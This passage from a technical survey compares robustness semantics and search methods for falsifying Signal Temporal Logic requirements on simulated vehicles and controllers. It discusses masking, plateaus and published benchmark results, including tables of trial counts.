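| Speed limit (9) | 5.7 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Minimum speed in third gear (5) | 0 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Speed leaves a band (8) | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| No fast driving followed by sudden braking (9) | 0.6 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| No sudden drop in engine speed (6) | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| No surge from low speed (36) | 30.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
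| No quick gear change (12) | 0 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Total (85) | 38.7 | 64.6 | 76.8 | 73.9 | 77.8 |

Learning without robustness broke 76.8 of the 85 requirements on average, about twice as many as plain random sampling. Adding robustness raised the average to 77.8 with the genetic algorithm but lowered it to 73.9 with hill climbing. Waga concludes that the genetic version is the best of the three. That is fair, since it never breaks fewer requirements on average than the version without robustness, but it leads by only one requirement overall.

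Most of that margin comes from the fourth family of requirements, which take a burst of speed and then hard braking at the right moment to break. The genetic version broke 6.9 of them on average and the random version 6.1, with little variation between runs, but the genetic version took 163 minutes against 101. Waga also ran smaller subsets of the low-speed family, and in two of them the random version fell behind, breaking on average 7.2 of 8 requirements and 10.8 of 12. The published standard deviations are consistent, in each case, with nine runs that broke every requirement and one that broke none. Robustness may have prevented that kind of bad run in the genetic version, but two bad runs are weak evidence.

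Guiding a search by robustness can also make it less effective. Hill climbing found violations of an average of 3.3 of the 6 requirements on sudden drops in engine speed, while random search for disagreements found violations of all 6. Waga attributes this to hill climbing getting stuck in local minima, which the genetic algorithm avoids with a larger and more varied population. Breach has a related problem with the third-gear requirements. The robustness value hardly changes while the car is in any other gear, so CMA-ES finds no better input nearby and stops.

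The comparison is a narrow test of robustness. The random version also gets information from every disagreement between machine and simulator, even on a run that meets the requirement, so robustness may have little to add. A graded score is also less useful with only four possible inputs at each step than in a continuous search. An optimiser like Breach's has no other source of information, and Breach did beat plain random sampling, by 64.6 requirements to 38.7. But those two differ in more than the objective, and the car in all of these trials has a conventional controller. Waga's experiment has no counterpart for learned controllers in the competition results.

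## Experiments on where the robustness value misleads the search

When a robustness-guided search stalls, as some did in Waga's experiment, the cause can be both the optimiser and the minima and maxima that STL uses to compute robustness. A minimum returns only its smallest input, so a run can move closer to a failure while its score stays the same. A rule for computing the score is called a quantitative semantics. The standard one uses minima and maxima, but researchers have proposed many others. Several experiments keep the simulator and the optimiser fixed and change only the semantics.

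### Masking between the parts of a formula

Suppose that at every moment the speed must be below 120 or the engine speed below 4750. To break this requirement, a run must reach both limits at the same moment. The robustness of an "or" is the maximum of the robustness values of its parts, so a moment at speed 118 and 4500 rpm scores max(2, 250) = 250. Each row below is closer to a failure than the one above it.

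| Speed | Engine speed (rpm) | Standard score | Score with each margin divided by its limit | Sum of the positive margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 4500 | 250 | 0.083 | 260 |
| 118 | 4500 | 250 | 0.053 | 252 |
| 125 | 4500 | 250 | 0.053 | 250 |
| 125 | 4740 | 10 | 0.002 | 10 |

The standard score is the same in three rows, although the car in one of them already exceeds the speed limit, because the engine speed masks the car's speed. Researchers call this the scale problem when it comes from the units. For example, measuring the engine speed in revolutions per hour instead of per minute would turn the 250 into 15,000.

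Dividing each margin by its limit breaks one of the ties, but *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) shows that bringing all quantities to a similar size can hinder the search. One requirement in the paper is that the speed stays below 135 and the engine speed below 4780 rpm. The score for "and" is the smaller of the two margins. A run that peaks at speed 120 and 4700 rpm scores min(15, 80) = 15, so the search tries to raise the speed. Measuring speed in a unit ten times finer gives the two quantities similar sizes, but the same run then scores min(150, 80) = 80. The search now tries to raise the engine speed, whose limit the car never exceeds. The table gives the number of successes in 30 trials, all with CMA-ES as the optimiser.

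| Speed multiplied by | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach, standard score | 29 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bandit method | 28 | 30 | 27 | 29 |

Breach does best when the speed values are so small that speed always determines the minimum. The search needs to work on the part of the formula that can fail, which a tester usually does not know in advance.

The bandit method avoids combining the two numbers. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the plays between trying them out and using the best one so far. Zhang and colleagues treat each part of the formula as a machine, and a play is a step of hill climbing on that part alone. The payout is the fraction by which the search has reduced the part's robustness so far:

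$$\frac{r_{\text{first}} - r_{\text{latest}}}{r_{\text{first}}}.$$

If the speed margin has fallen from 60 to 15 and the engine margin from 1780 to 1335, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. Each reward is the fraction by which the margin fell, so the units don't matter. A bonus for parts the program has rarely chosen, like the one in the tree search described earlier, keeps it from dropping a part too soon.

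An "or" fails only when both parts fail at the same moment, so the program scores each part only at moments when the other already fails. At speed 125 in the first table, it would score only the engine margin. This works if each part is fairly easy to make fail separately; otherwise there are no moments to score.

The method also helped without any artificial change of units. Zhang and colleagues varied the constants in 11 formulas to get 60 requirements, and for every formula the bandit version succeeded more often on average than Breach. For the two formulas about the magnet with the neural-network controller, the average number of successes in 30 trials rose from 20.8 to 22.6 and from 27.2 to 30, a modest gain on a benchmark that Breach already handled fairly well.

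The bandit method handles only formulas with two parts. ForeSee, one of the competition tools, handles larger formulas with QB-robustness (2021). QB-robustness computes a number for one subformula, chosen by Monte Carlo tree search, and uses only Boolean verdicts for the parts beside it. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) also keeps the parts of an "and" separate by treating them as constraints in an optimisation problem.

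### Masking over time

Robustness for "always" is a minimum over time, so it depends only on the worst instant. The first run in the next table is the gentle-braking run from the car-following example, and the other two are invented. Each run has five samples, one second apart, and the gap must stay above 5 metres.

| Gap minus 5 (m) | Minimum | Mean | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 4, 1.5, 0.7, 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.18 | 0.35 |
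| 3, 1.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.32 | 0.20 |
| 30, 20, 10, 3, 0.2 | 0.2 | 12.64 | 0.18 |

In the second run, the car stays close to the limit for four samples, and a small disturbance at any of them could cause a violation, yet the minimum is no lower than in the first run. The mean differs between these two runs, but it makes the third run look by far the safest, even though that car ends up 20 centimetres from a violation.

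The additive score comes from Lidén Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*. If two parts of an "and" hold with margins $x$ and $y$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{1/x + 1/y},$$

the formula for two electrical resistors in parallel. If both parts fail, the sizes of the violations add up. "Always" applies the same rule to all the samples, with a correction for the time between them. "Or" works the other way round and adds the margins if both parts hold, which gives the last column of the table on speed and engine speed.

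The additive score ranks the third run as the most dangerous because small margins dominate a sum of reciprocals. However, many samples with moderate margins can still outweigh one near miss. Suppose a run has 50 samples, 49 with a margin of 3 and one with a margin of 1. Its score is about 0.058. Another run of 50 samples has a margin of 10 except for one sample at 0.2. This run came much closer to failing, but its score is about 0.101. The search favors lower scores, so it prefers the run whose smallest margin was 1.

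Lidén Eddeland and colleagues store each result as a Valued Boolean, which pairs a true-or-false verdict with a non-negative number. A tester can therefore change the rules for computing the number without affecting the verdict, and can use different rules for different operators in one formula.

Akazaki and Hasuo extend STL with averaged operators. To score their averaged "eventually", they compute the positive robustness the formula would have with each deadline up to the real one, then take the mean. In the airbag example, the standard score is 1 for any airbag that opens in time. With the averaged operator, an airbag that opens after 1 of the 10 milliseconds scores 0.9, and one that opens after 9.99 scores 0.001, so a search can follow the decrease towards a late airbag. However, a more expressive logic generally takes more computation to evaluate.

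Other averaging rules come from control engineering, where a program maximises the score to find good inputs. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) scales all margins to lie between −1 and 1. If all $m$ parts of an "and" hold, the score is

$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1+\rho_i)\Big)^{1/m} - 1,$$

and if any part fails, it is the sum of the negative margins divided by $m$. Margins of 0.1 and 0.5 give 0.28, and margins of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.45, while the standard score is 0.1 in both cases. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016), in *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness*, likewise designed their averaging semantics for a controller that plans ahead. Falsification has a different need, since a single bad instant is all it takes to break an "always" requirement.

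The causation distance that CRLFal uses as its reward avoids masking over time within a single run, because it scores each instant separately.

### A cruise controller under two semantics

*Evaluating Two Semantics for Falsification using an Autonomous Driving Example* (Ramezani, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019), a study from Chalmers University of Technology, shows masking over time across a whole range of driving scenarios. In each 30-second simulation, a car with adaptive cruise control follows a lead car. The controller is a conventional one from a Simulink demonstration. The scenarios vary in the lead car's initial acceleration, from 0 to 3 m/s², and a later acceleration, from −3 to 0 m/s².

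The gap must always exceed $d_{\min}$, the shortest distance at which the ego vehicle can still avoid a collision if the lead car brakes as hard as it can. If the ego vehicle drives at $v_e$ and the lead car at $v_l$, then

$$d_{\min} = v_e t_r + \tfrac{1}{2} a\, t_r^2 + \frac{(v_e + a\, t_r)^2}{2 b_e} - \frac{v_l^2}{2 b_l},$$

or zero if this is negative. The response time $t_r$ is 0.1 seconds, $a = 3$ m/s² is the ego vehicle's highest acceleration, and the braking rates are $b_e = 2.5$ and $b_l = 3$ m/s². At 30 m/s for both cars, $d_{\min}$ is about 37 metres, compared with the 52 metres at which the controller aims. Ramezani and colleagues chose this requirement over a plain "no collision" because it makes falsification much easier. It also means that a run can fail without a crash.

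They simulated a 20 by 20 grid of scenarios and scored each of the 400 runs twice, once with the standard minimum margin over time and once with a score that uses the mean margin for runs that pass. The two scores had the same sign in every scenario but differed where the lead car accelerates hard and barely brakes. In those scenarios the ego vehicle never exceeds its set speed of 30 m/s, so the cars drift apart and the smallest margin is the one at time zero, before the scenario has had any effect. The minimum is therefore identical across a corner of the grid, and an optimiser that starts there has no slope to follow. The mean does vary there, because it rises as the cars move further apart.

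In the worst case, the lead car accelerates at 3 m/s² and then brakes at the same rate. The ego vehicle has sped up in the meantime and switches too late from holding its speed to holding its distance. The gap drops below $d_{\min}$ after about 14 seconds, and the cars collide after about 22.

Ramezani and colleagues ran no optimiser and state that they did not aim to compare efficiency. Their map shows that the plateau exists, but a search with random starting points would often begin outside it, and they do not estimate how many extra simulations a search would need because of the plateau. The example also favours the mean, because none of its scenarios resembles the third run in the table above, where the average is high despite a near miss.

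### Rules whose condition never arises

"If $A$ then $B$" means "not $A$, or $B$", so a run satisfies it vacuously if $A$ never happens. Consider the rule that whenever a pedestrian is within 10 metres, the car must drive slower than 5 m/s. In one run the pedestrian comes no closer than 10.2 metres as the car passes at 12 m/s, which scores max(0.2, −7) = 0.2. In another run the pedestrian is 6 metres away and the car drives at 3 m/s, which scores max(−4, 2) = 2. The search selects the first run because its score is lower, although that run never tested the rule. If pedestrians in the scenario cannot come any closer when the car drives at that speed, for example because of a railing, the search will keep refining runs that never trigger the condition.

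Lidén Eddeland and colleagues multiply the robustness of the condition by a constant $k$ before applying "or". With $k = 100$, the run that never tests the rule scores 20 and the other still scores 2, so the search now favors runs in which the condition arises. The bandit method has a similar effect because it scores $B$ only when $A$ holds. Interface-aware STL takes more work to set up because the engineer has to declare which signals are inputs and which are outputs. The program then separately measures how close the inputs come to triggering the rule and how well the outputs satisfy it.

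The clearest experimental result comes from an automatic transmission rule that says that in fourth gear with the throttle between 45 and 50, the engine speed must stay below a limit for the first 20 seconds. With a limit of 3000, the standard and additive searches both found a violation in all 20 trials. With a limit of 3500, the standard search found a violation in none of the trials, and the additive search found one in 19. The additive version changes how both "and" and the condition are treated, so it is unclear which change caused the improvement. But one would expect both to help with this rule, because its condition is narrow and has three parts.

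### Plateaus and slopes that lead the wrong way

Some signals are discrete, such as a car's gear or a perception system's true-or-false detection flag. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues give a predicate such as "the gear is 4" a fixed robustness, positive or negative. Every run that stays out of fourth gear then has the same standard score, so the score adds no information to the Boolean verdict. They tested "the car never enters fourth gear" over windows of three lengths, with 20 trials each, and the standard score did about as well as a constant score that contained only the verdict. The search succeeded in 0, 9 and 17 trials with the standard score, 0, 10 and 17 with the additive score, and 0, 11 and 16 with the constant score.

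An additive score can guide the search when a requirement has many such predicates, because it reflects how many of them have the right value and for how long. One requirement lists which gear the car is in during five time windows, and the search has to violate every clause at once. The search succeeded in 15 of 20 trials with the additive score, and in 4 with each of the standard and constant scores.

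Some plateaus come from the way engineers write requirements. At Volvo Cars, test engineers draw them as Simulink diagrams whose final block outputs 1 or 0. If a tool monitors that output directly, the robustness has only two values. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues instead wrote a program that translates the diagrams into STL, where the robustness of "engine speed below its limit and vehicle speed below its limit" again depends on the distance to the limits. They translated 94 requirements for an electric motor and a battery. The formulas for the motor have 61 operators on average and up to 336, so masking can still occur in many places after the translation. If a diagram contains a feedback loop that matches no template, the program treats the loop as a black box with a two-valued output, and the plateau returns.

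A slope can also lead away from the failure. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues built a small system to demonstrate this. It has two constant inputs, $u_1$ and $u_2$, between 0 and 1. Its output is negative, which is a violation, if both inputs are at least 0.9. Everywhere else it is

$$y = 2\big((u_1+1)^2 + (u_2+1)^2\big).$$

The robustness is about 14.3 at (0.89, 0.89), right next to the failing corner, but 4 at (0, 0), the farthest point from it. Any search that follows the score downhill therefore goes to the wrong corner. The search found the failure in 3 of 20 trials with the standard score, 3 of 20 with the additive score, and all 20 with a constant score, which took 373 simulations on average. Uniform random sampling would have needed about 100 simulations, since the failing corner covers 1% of the square and uniform draws do not drift as an unguided optimiser does.

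### The same search with different scores

The constant score, which is 100 for every passing run and −100 for every failing one, serves as the control that the competition lacks. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues ran simulated annealing separately with this score, the standard score and the additive score, using the same inputs and a limit of 1000 simulations. The table shows some of the results as the number of successes in 20 trials.

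| Requirement | Standard | Additive | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed reaches 2000 within 40 seconds | 14 | 20 | 0 |
| Speed stays at or below 85, or engine speed reaches 4500 (harder setting) | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Error in the air-fuel ratio stays below 17% | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Each new gear lasts for a minimum time (middle setting) | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Gears in five time windows | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Fourth-gear rule with a limit of 3500 | 0 | 19 | 0 |

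Excluding the deliberately deceptive system, each score was tested in 580 trials across 29 settings. The standard score succeeded in 330 trials, the additive score in 358 and the constant score in 227, so a graded score clearly helped overall. The additive score's lead over the standard score comes entirely from the last two rows of the table. Without them, the standard score would lead by 326 to 324. A fourth score, with the right sign but a random size, did worse than the other three on every example, so a score with a misleading size can be worse for the search than a constant score.

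The totals include an analogue-to-digital converter whose published results are hard to reconcile. Its three states must all stay between −1 and 1, and searches found violations only for the third. Yet the search using the constant score succeeds in all 20 trials on the full requirement and in only 5 on the third state alone, apparently with the same inputs. The paper probably lists the additive and constant results for the three input ranges in reverse order. Correcting the order would not change the totals, but it would remove one of the paper's examples of additive scoring doing harm.

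The broadest comparison is in *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*, a 2026 book chapter by Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues. They built 11 semantics into Breach, all with Nelder–Mead as the optimiser, and ran six on nine transmission requirements from the competition. For each requirement, they ran ten searches per semantics, with at most 300 simulations per search.

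| Semantics | Successes on AT1 (of 10) | Successes on the other eight (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 79 |
| Sum-Min ("or" adds, "and" takes the minimum) | 9 | 80 |
| Additive | 5 | 80 |
| TeLEx (built for learning formulas from examples) | 0 | 80 |
| Constant | 0 | 79 |
| Sum-Product ("or" adds, "and" multiplies) | 0 | 75 |

Eight of the nine requirements are so easy that the constant score does as well as the standard one. The exception is AT1, the speed limit of 120. With the same program, optimiser, inputs and budget, the search succeeds eight times with the standard score and never with the constant score, which gives only the verdict. This is the cleanest evidence in this literature that the graded value itself can matter.

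The gap between the three best semantics on AT1 (8, 9 and 5 successes), however, can only be due to chance. AT1 is "always" with a single predicate, and by the chapter's definitions the standard, Sum-Min and additive scores are identical for a passing run of such a formula. This version of the additive score changes "and" and "or" but leaves "always" as a minimum.

Chen and colleagues also counted the simulations needed to find the first failure on five other problems, including a projectile that must miss a small area and a vehicle that must avoid an obstacle. On four of them, the search took the same number of simulations with the standard, additive and Sum-Min scores, between 26 and 65 depending on the problem. On the fifth, it took 352, 365 and 365 respectively. Nelder–Mead uses only the order of the scores, so all three must have ranked the candidates alike on those four problems. With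 the constant score, the search took between 63 and 560 simulations. Scores that multiply margins sometimes did badly, with up to 397 simulations on problems where the search took 65 or fewer with the standard score, because products of many margins become extremely large or small.

The experiment with the most trials per pairing is in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, from October 2026. It tests a semi-linear semantics designed for encrypted computation, in which a tester and a manufacturer compute a robustness value without showing each other the formula or the trajectory. Additions are almost free in that setting, and maxima are expensive. The semi-linear semantics therefore replaces the maximum in "or" with an average:

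$$\rho_{\text{lin}}(\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\rho_{\text{lin}}(\varphi_1) + \rho_{\text{lin}}(\varphi_2)\big).$$

"And" is still a minimum, "eventually" becomes an average over the window, and each failing predicate contributes 0. In the speed and engine speed example, the score is half the sum of the positive margins, so it reflects progress on the speed.

The trials used models of a bicycle, a kite, a quadcopter and an F-16 jet, with three formulas each. Simulated annealing in Ψ-TaLiRo ran 100 times for each formula with each semantics. The falsification rate did not differ significantly between the two semantics for any of the 12 formulas. The lowest p-value was 0.066, close to the average of about 0.08 expected for the lowest of 12 p-values if the two semantics were equally good.

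The experiment's design limits its conclusions in two ways. With success rates around 70%, it would miss a true difference of ten percentage points on one formula about two times in three. The experimenters also selected formulas that the standard score falsifies between 55% and 90% of the time. This range can show whether a new semantics does worse, but it excludes formulas on which the standard score nearly always fails, like the fourth-gear rule, where a different semantics could help most. The result is still useful for the paper's purpose, which was to check that encrypted monitoring that needs less computation doesn't greatly harm the search.

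### What the repairs keep and what they give up

A falsification tool usually stops at the first negative score, so it can miss a real failure if the score's sign disagrees with the verdict. Chen and colleagues give conditions that rule this out. They split the score into a positive and a negative part and look at how each operator combines nonnegative numbers. The rule for "and" must give 0 if either number is 0, and the rule for "or" must give 0 if both are. Minima and products meet the condition for "and", while maxima and sums meet the one for "or". The temporal operators follow the same pattern.

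The conditions exposed an error in a published cumulative semantics, which adds up scores over time instead of picking one moment. Suppose a signal has the values 1, 3 and −5, and the requirement forbids "$x$ stays at or above 0 until it reaches 2". The signal stays above 0 and reaches 2 by the second sample, so the run violates the requirement, and its standard robustness is −1. The cumulative score adds the amounts by which the "until" is missed at the other two samples, which total 8, and subtracts 1 for the sample where it is met. The result is +7, a positive score for a run that violates the requirement.

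Smoothing can cause the same problem. The cumulative semantics also replaces the maximum of $x$ and $y$ with $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(e^{\beta x} + e^{\beta y})$. With $\beta = 10$, the smooth maximum of −0.1 and 0 is about +0.03, so a predicate that fails by 0.1 still adds a positive amount. In Chen and colleagues' trials, searches using this semantics found no failure on any of the five problems. The scores varied between runs but were always positive.

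Correct signs are not enough for a useful search. One of the 11 semantics uses a minimum for every operator and meets all the conditions, but its score was 0 for every run, and it found no failures either.

It is harder to preserve the neighbourhood guarantee, under which a score of 0.7 means that every trajectory less than 0.7 away has the same verdict. A new score preserves the guarantee if it is never further from zero than the standard score. The semi-linear semantics provably meets this condition, because its score is positive and no larger than the standard score when the standard score is positive, and 0 otherwise. The guaranteed neighbourhood around a passing run may be smaller, and the score does not measure how severe a violation is, but a search that stops at the first violation does not need that measure. Akazaki and Hasuo's averaged "eventually" also never exceeds the standard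 value on a passing run.

Averaging the margins loses the guarantee that the robustness value never overstates the distance to a violation. The third car-following run has a mean margin of 12.64 metres but is 0.2 metres from a violation. The arithmetic-geometric mean also exceeds the smallest margin whenever the margins differ. The additive "or" can overstate the distance too. If the requirement is "speed below 120, or speed below 120", a run at 110 scores 20, although a change of 10 would violate it. The bandit method keeps the standard values and changes only which part of the requirement the search works on, so each part keeps its guarantee.

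This conflict is easy to avoid in most test campaigns because a tool doesn't have to report the same number that guides its search. It can search with a mean or an additive score, use a Boolean monitor to identify which runs fail, and then compute the standard robustness of the runs an engineer wants to inspect.

No semantics performs best on all of these benchmarks. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues conclude that the best choice depends on both the system and the specification, which makes it hard to choose for a system one can only simulate. Chen and colleagues advise engineers to try several. Because simulations take up most of the running time, Ramezani and colleagues suggest computing several scores for every run and having a higher-level algorithm use them all during the search.

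## Simulator experiments on neural-network controllers and driving systems

The competition's two neural-network controllers, for the magnet and the steam condenser, take only a few numbers as input. Researchers have also run falsification on controllers trained by reinforcement learning, on a car that steers by lidar, and on driving systems that use a camera to detect pedestrians. Most of these experiments compare one guided search with another, so they don't isolate the effect of the graded robustness score.

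### Eight trained controllers and their linear stand-ins

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems through the Lens of Synthesized Proxy Programs*, tested eight controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The systems include a pole balanced on a cart, a quadcopter, a single car, and platoons of four and eight cars. The networks have 440 to 1,200 neurons and take 2 to 18 numbers as input. Every requirement is an "always" formula over 200 or 300 time steps. For example, the single car must always keep its heading within 90 degrees and stay within 2 metres of the centreline. The search chooses inputs from the same ranges used to train the controllers.

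The eight come from a published set of 15. Shi and colleagues left out the other seven because they had never violated a requirement in earlier experiments. The study therefore can't show whether the search would find a failure in a controller that looks safe.

The Synthify tool uses the surrogate loop described earlier, but its surrogate imitates only the neural network. The surrogate is a small program made of one or a few linear controllers. Each search targets one part of the requirement, such as the upper limit on the heading. Synthify picks this part at random 90% of the time and otherwise picks the part with the lowest robustness so far. It then uses simulated annealing to look for an input that violates the chosen part.

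The baseline, Ψ-TaLiRo, also used simulated annealing, but it searched on the real network and tried to violate the whole requirement at once. Shi and colleagues ran 50 searches per system with each tool and repeated this ten times. Synthify found a violation in every search.

| System | Parts in the requirement | Ψ-TaLiRo: successful searches | Ψ-TaLiRo: parts violated | Synthify: parts violated |
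|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 8 | 99.8% | 50% | 98.6% |
| Pendulum | 4 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Quadcopter | 4 | 99% | 75% | 100% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 96.2% | 50% | 100% |
| Lane keeping | 2 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Four-car platoon | 14 | 42% | 7.1% | 76.4% |
| Eight-car platoon | 30 | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Oscillator | 1 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues then removed pieces of Synthify to see what each contributed. Without the imitation program, the success rate fell from 100% to 51.7%, close to the baseline's average of 54.5%, so the program accounts for the extra failures. Removing the step that picks one part of the requirement left the success rate at 100% but cut the share of parts violated from 83.9% to 46.0%, which shows that this step makes the failures more varied.

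An imitation that runs faster than the real network speeds up each search, but it is less clear why it also makes more of a fixed number of searches succeed. On the two platoons, every input that made the imitation violate the requirement also made the real network violate it. Yet Ψ-TaLiRo, searching on the real network, found no violation in 58% of its searches with four cars and in all of its searches with eight. Perhaps the robustness value has a steadier slope with a linear controller, but the experiment doesn't test this.

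The main comparison doesn't show how much the graded robustness score helps the search, because both tools minimise it. Ψ-TaLiRo can also sample uniformly at random, but Shi and colleagues left that option out because earlier work had found annealing more effective. On the four systems where the baseline succeeded at least 96% of the time, random sampling might have done as well.

A smaller experiment tested how well robustness guides Synthify's choice of which part to attack. Synthify violated an average of 59.8% of the parts when it always attacked the one with the lowest robustness, 83.3% when it always picked at random, and 93.3% with the 90% mixture. Always following robustness did no better than random choice on any of the eight systems. This is another case of masking, since the part with the lowest robustness tends to be the easiest to violate, and the search keeps returning to it.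 The goal here was to violate many different parts, so this may not matter to a tester who wants only one failure.

With the imitation program in place, simulating the physical system took 66% of the running time and the real network took only 5%. A simulator that renders camera images would probably take an even larger share, so a controller that needs less computation would save little time there.

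### A lidar car among obstacles

*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulated car on a winding track. The car scans the track with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and turns each scan into a 100-by-50-pixel image. A network trained by reinforcement learning reads these images and sets the acceleration and steering. The car has to reach the end of the track without touching an obstacle or the shoulder. On tracks of three lengths, the search tries to place three round obstacles where they will make the car crash.

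Elimelech and colleagues argue against relying on robustness optimisation in a setting like this. Standard tools treat the input as a signal whose values the tester can set freely, but a lidar image depends on where the car has already driven, so the tester can't choose it in advance. The tools also require a fixed number of variables in continuous ranges, while a scene can contain any number of objects. Some requirements have no natural margin, such as a rule that the car must pass an obstacle on a particular side. Even where a margin exists, such as the distance from a crash, it can jump when an obstacle moves slightly, because the car may then pass it on the other side. The failures then lie in many small, scattered regions of the search space.

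Their last objection is to the optimisers, which usually follow a single line of candidates, discard the old ones and can't go back. An optimiser also tracks only the inputs, so it may try many obstacle layouts without detecting that the car drove the same path through all of them.

Only some of these objections concern robustness itself. The first disappears when the tester chooses the scene instead of the sensor signal, and Elimelech and colleagues ran the older search methods with that change. The complaint about discarded candidates applies more to simulated annealing than to Bayesian optimisation, which fits its model to every result so far. The jumps are more serious because they affect any search guided by a margin.

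Their alternative, meta-planning, borrows from robot motion planning. It grows a tree of simulated scenes:

1. Simulate a random scene and store it.
2. Choose a stored scene and replace some of its obstacles, usually with ones nearby.
3. Find the first moment at which the car's lidar would notice the change, and simulate only from there.
4. If the car crashes, stop. Otherwise, store the new scene and return to step 2.

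The versions differ in how they choose a scene in step 2. The random tree picks a stored scene at random. The greedy tree picks the one where the car came closest to a collision. The exploring tree does the same 80% of the time, and otherwise draws a random layout and picks the stored scene most like it. The table gives the average number of scenes tested before the first crash, over 20 searches, with the number of simulated control steps in brackets.

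| Search | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 84 (3,009) | 182 (11,564) | 240 (21,726) |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 (3,457) | 193 (12,586) | 211 (19,357) |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 (2,199) | 123 (7,901) | 156 (14,411) |
| Random tree | 112 (3,354) | 133 (6,537) | 197 (12,673) |
| Greedy tree | 78 (2,509) | 115 (5,503) | 143 (10,372) |
| Exploring tree | 57 (1,766) | 96 (4,703) | 110 (7,518) |

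The random and greedy trees differ only in whether a graded score chooses the next scene, so comparing them isolates the effect of a graded objective. The score reduced the number of tests by 30%, 14% and 27%. Elimelech and colleagues present it as a simple heuristic that replaces robustness. However, it is the car's smallest distance to an obstacle or the shoulder during the run, which is also what STL's "always" would compute for "never touch an obstacle or the shoulder". The score ignores the rule about reaching the end of the track. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a robustness-like score than the paper suggests, though it is evidence against following that score without exploring.

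These averages are noisy, however. With uniform sampling, the number of tests before the first failure has a standard deviation about as large as its mean, so an average over 20 searches has a standard error of about 22%. If the tree searches vary as much, chance alone could explain the gap between the random and greedy trees on any one track. The gap has the same direction on all three tracks, so a real benefit is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The exploring tree's lead over uniform sampling on the long track (110 tests against 240) is less likely to be due to chance.

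The genetic algorithm used the same distance score but did only about as well as uniform sampling. As in the competition, a graded score helped little without a search method suited to the problem.

### Sim-ATAV's five requirements

Sim-ATAV's driving system is only partly learned. A neural network called SqueezeDet finds cars and pedestrians in images from a simulated camera, and hand-written rules decide when to brake. In their 2019 study, Tuncali and colleagues wrote five requirements for it:

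- **R1:** The ego vehicle never collides with an object.
- **R2:** A sensor detects any visible object within a set time.
- **R3:** The error in an object's estimated position doesn't stay too large for too long.
- **R4:** No collision follows shortly after a period in which a sensor missed or misplaced the object.
- **R5:** The car doesn't brake hard for long without a predicted collision, and it doesn't release the brakes three times in quick succession.

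With $W$ for "the object is visible to the sensor" and $D$ for "the sensor detects it", R2 is

$$\mathbf{G}\big((W \wedge \neg D) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,t_1]}(D \vee \neg W)\big).$$

R1 covers the whole vehicle, R2 and R3 cover its sensors, and R4 connects the two. A tester who finds a violation of R4 knows that perception failed just before the crash and has a place to start debugging, though this correlation doesn't prove that the failure caused the crash. R4 also filters out many collisions that the ego vehicle could not have avoided.

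### Covering arrays

A driving scene has many discrete settings, such as the model of a parked car or the colour of a pedestrian's trousers. Robustness need not rise or fall steadily as a colour code changes, so *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) handles these settings with covering arrays, a method from software testing. A covering array is a short list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two settings (or any three, in a stronger version).

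The simulated scene was a street with parked cars and a pedestrian who steps out between them, walks across and turns back. It had 16 settings. Thirteen were discrete: ten for the colours and models of five cars, two for the pedestrian's clothes and one for fog. The other three were continuous: the pedestrian's speed and the starting positions of the ego vehicle and one parked car. Reducing each continuous setting to four levels gives 31.25 billion combinations. A covering array of 47 tests includes all 2,562 pairs of values from different settings.

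Testing every pair of settings may not be enough to find a neural network's errors. In an example from the 2019 study, the detector found both a car and a pedestrian when the car's paint and the pedestrian's trousers were blue. When both were white, it missed the car, and with a different model of white car, it missed the pedestrian instead. Such errors depend on three settings at once. Three settings with five values each have 125 combinations, so an array of 47 tests can include at most 38% of them.

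### The comparison with random search

In the 2018 study, collisions were easy to find, so Tuncali and colleagues looked for something harder, which they call glancing cases. These are runs in which the car barely hits something or barely misses it. The search therefore minimised the absolute value of the robustness, $|\rho|$, which is zero on the boundary between passing and failing. They compared three methods, with 20 trials of 200 simulations each:

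- Random search draws all 16 settings at random.
- The second method runs the 47 array tests, keeps the discrete settings of the tests closest to the boundary, and spends the other 153 simulations on random values for the continuous settings.
- The third does the same, but simulated annealing chooses the continuous values.

The third method came closest to the boundary on average, followed by the second and then random search. The second and third methods differ only in how they search the continuous settings, so comparing them isolates the effect of the graded score on that part of the search. Both had already used the score to choose the discrete settings. But annealing minimises $|\rho|$, which is also the study's measure of success. The result therefore shows that annealing works as an optimiser on this scene, not that it finds more failures or finds them sooner.

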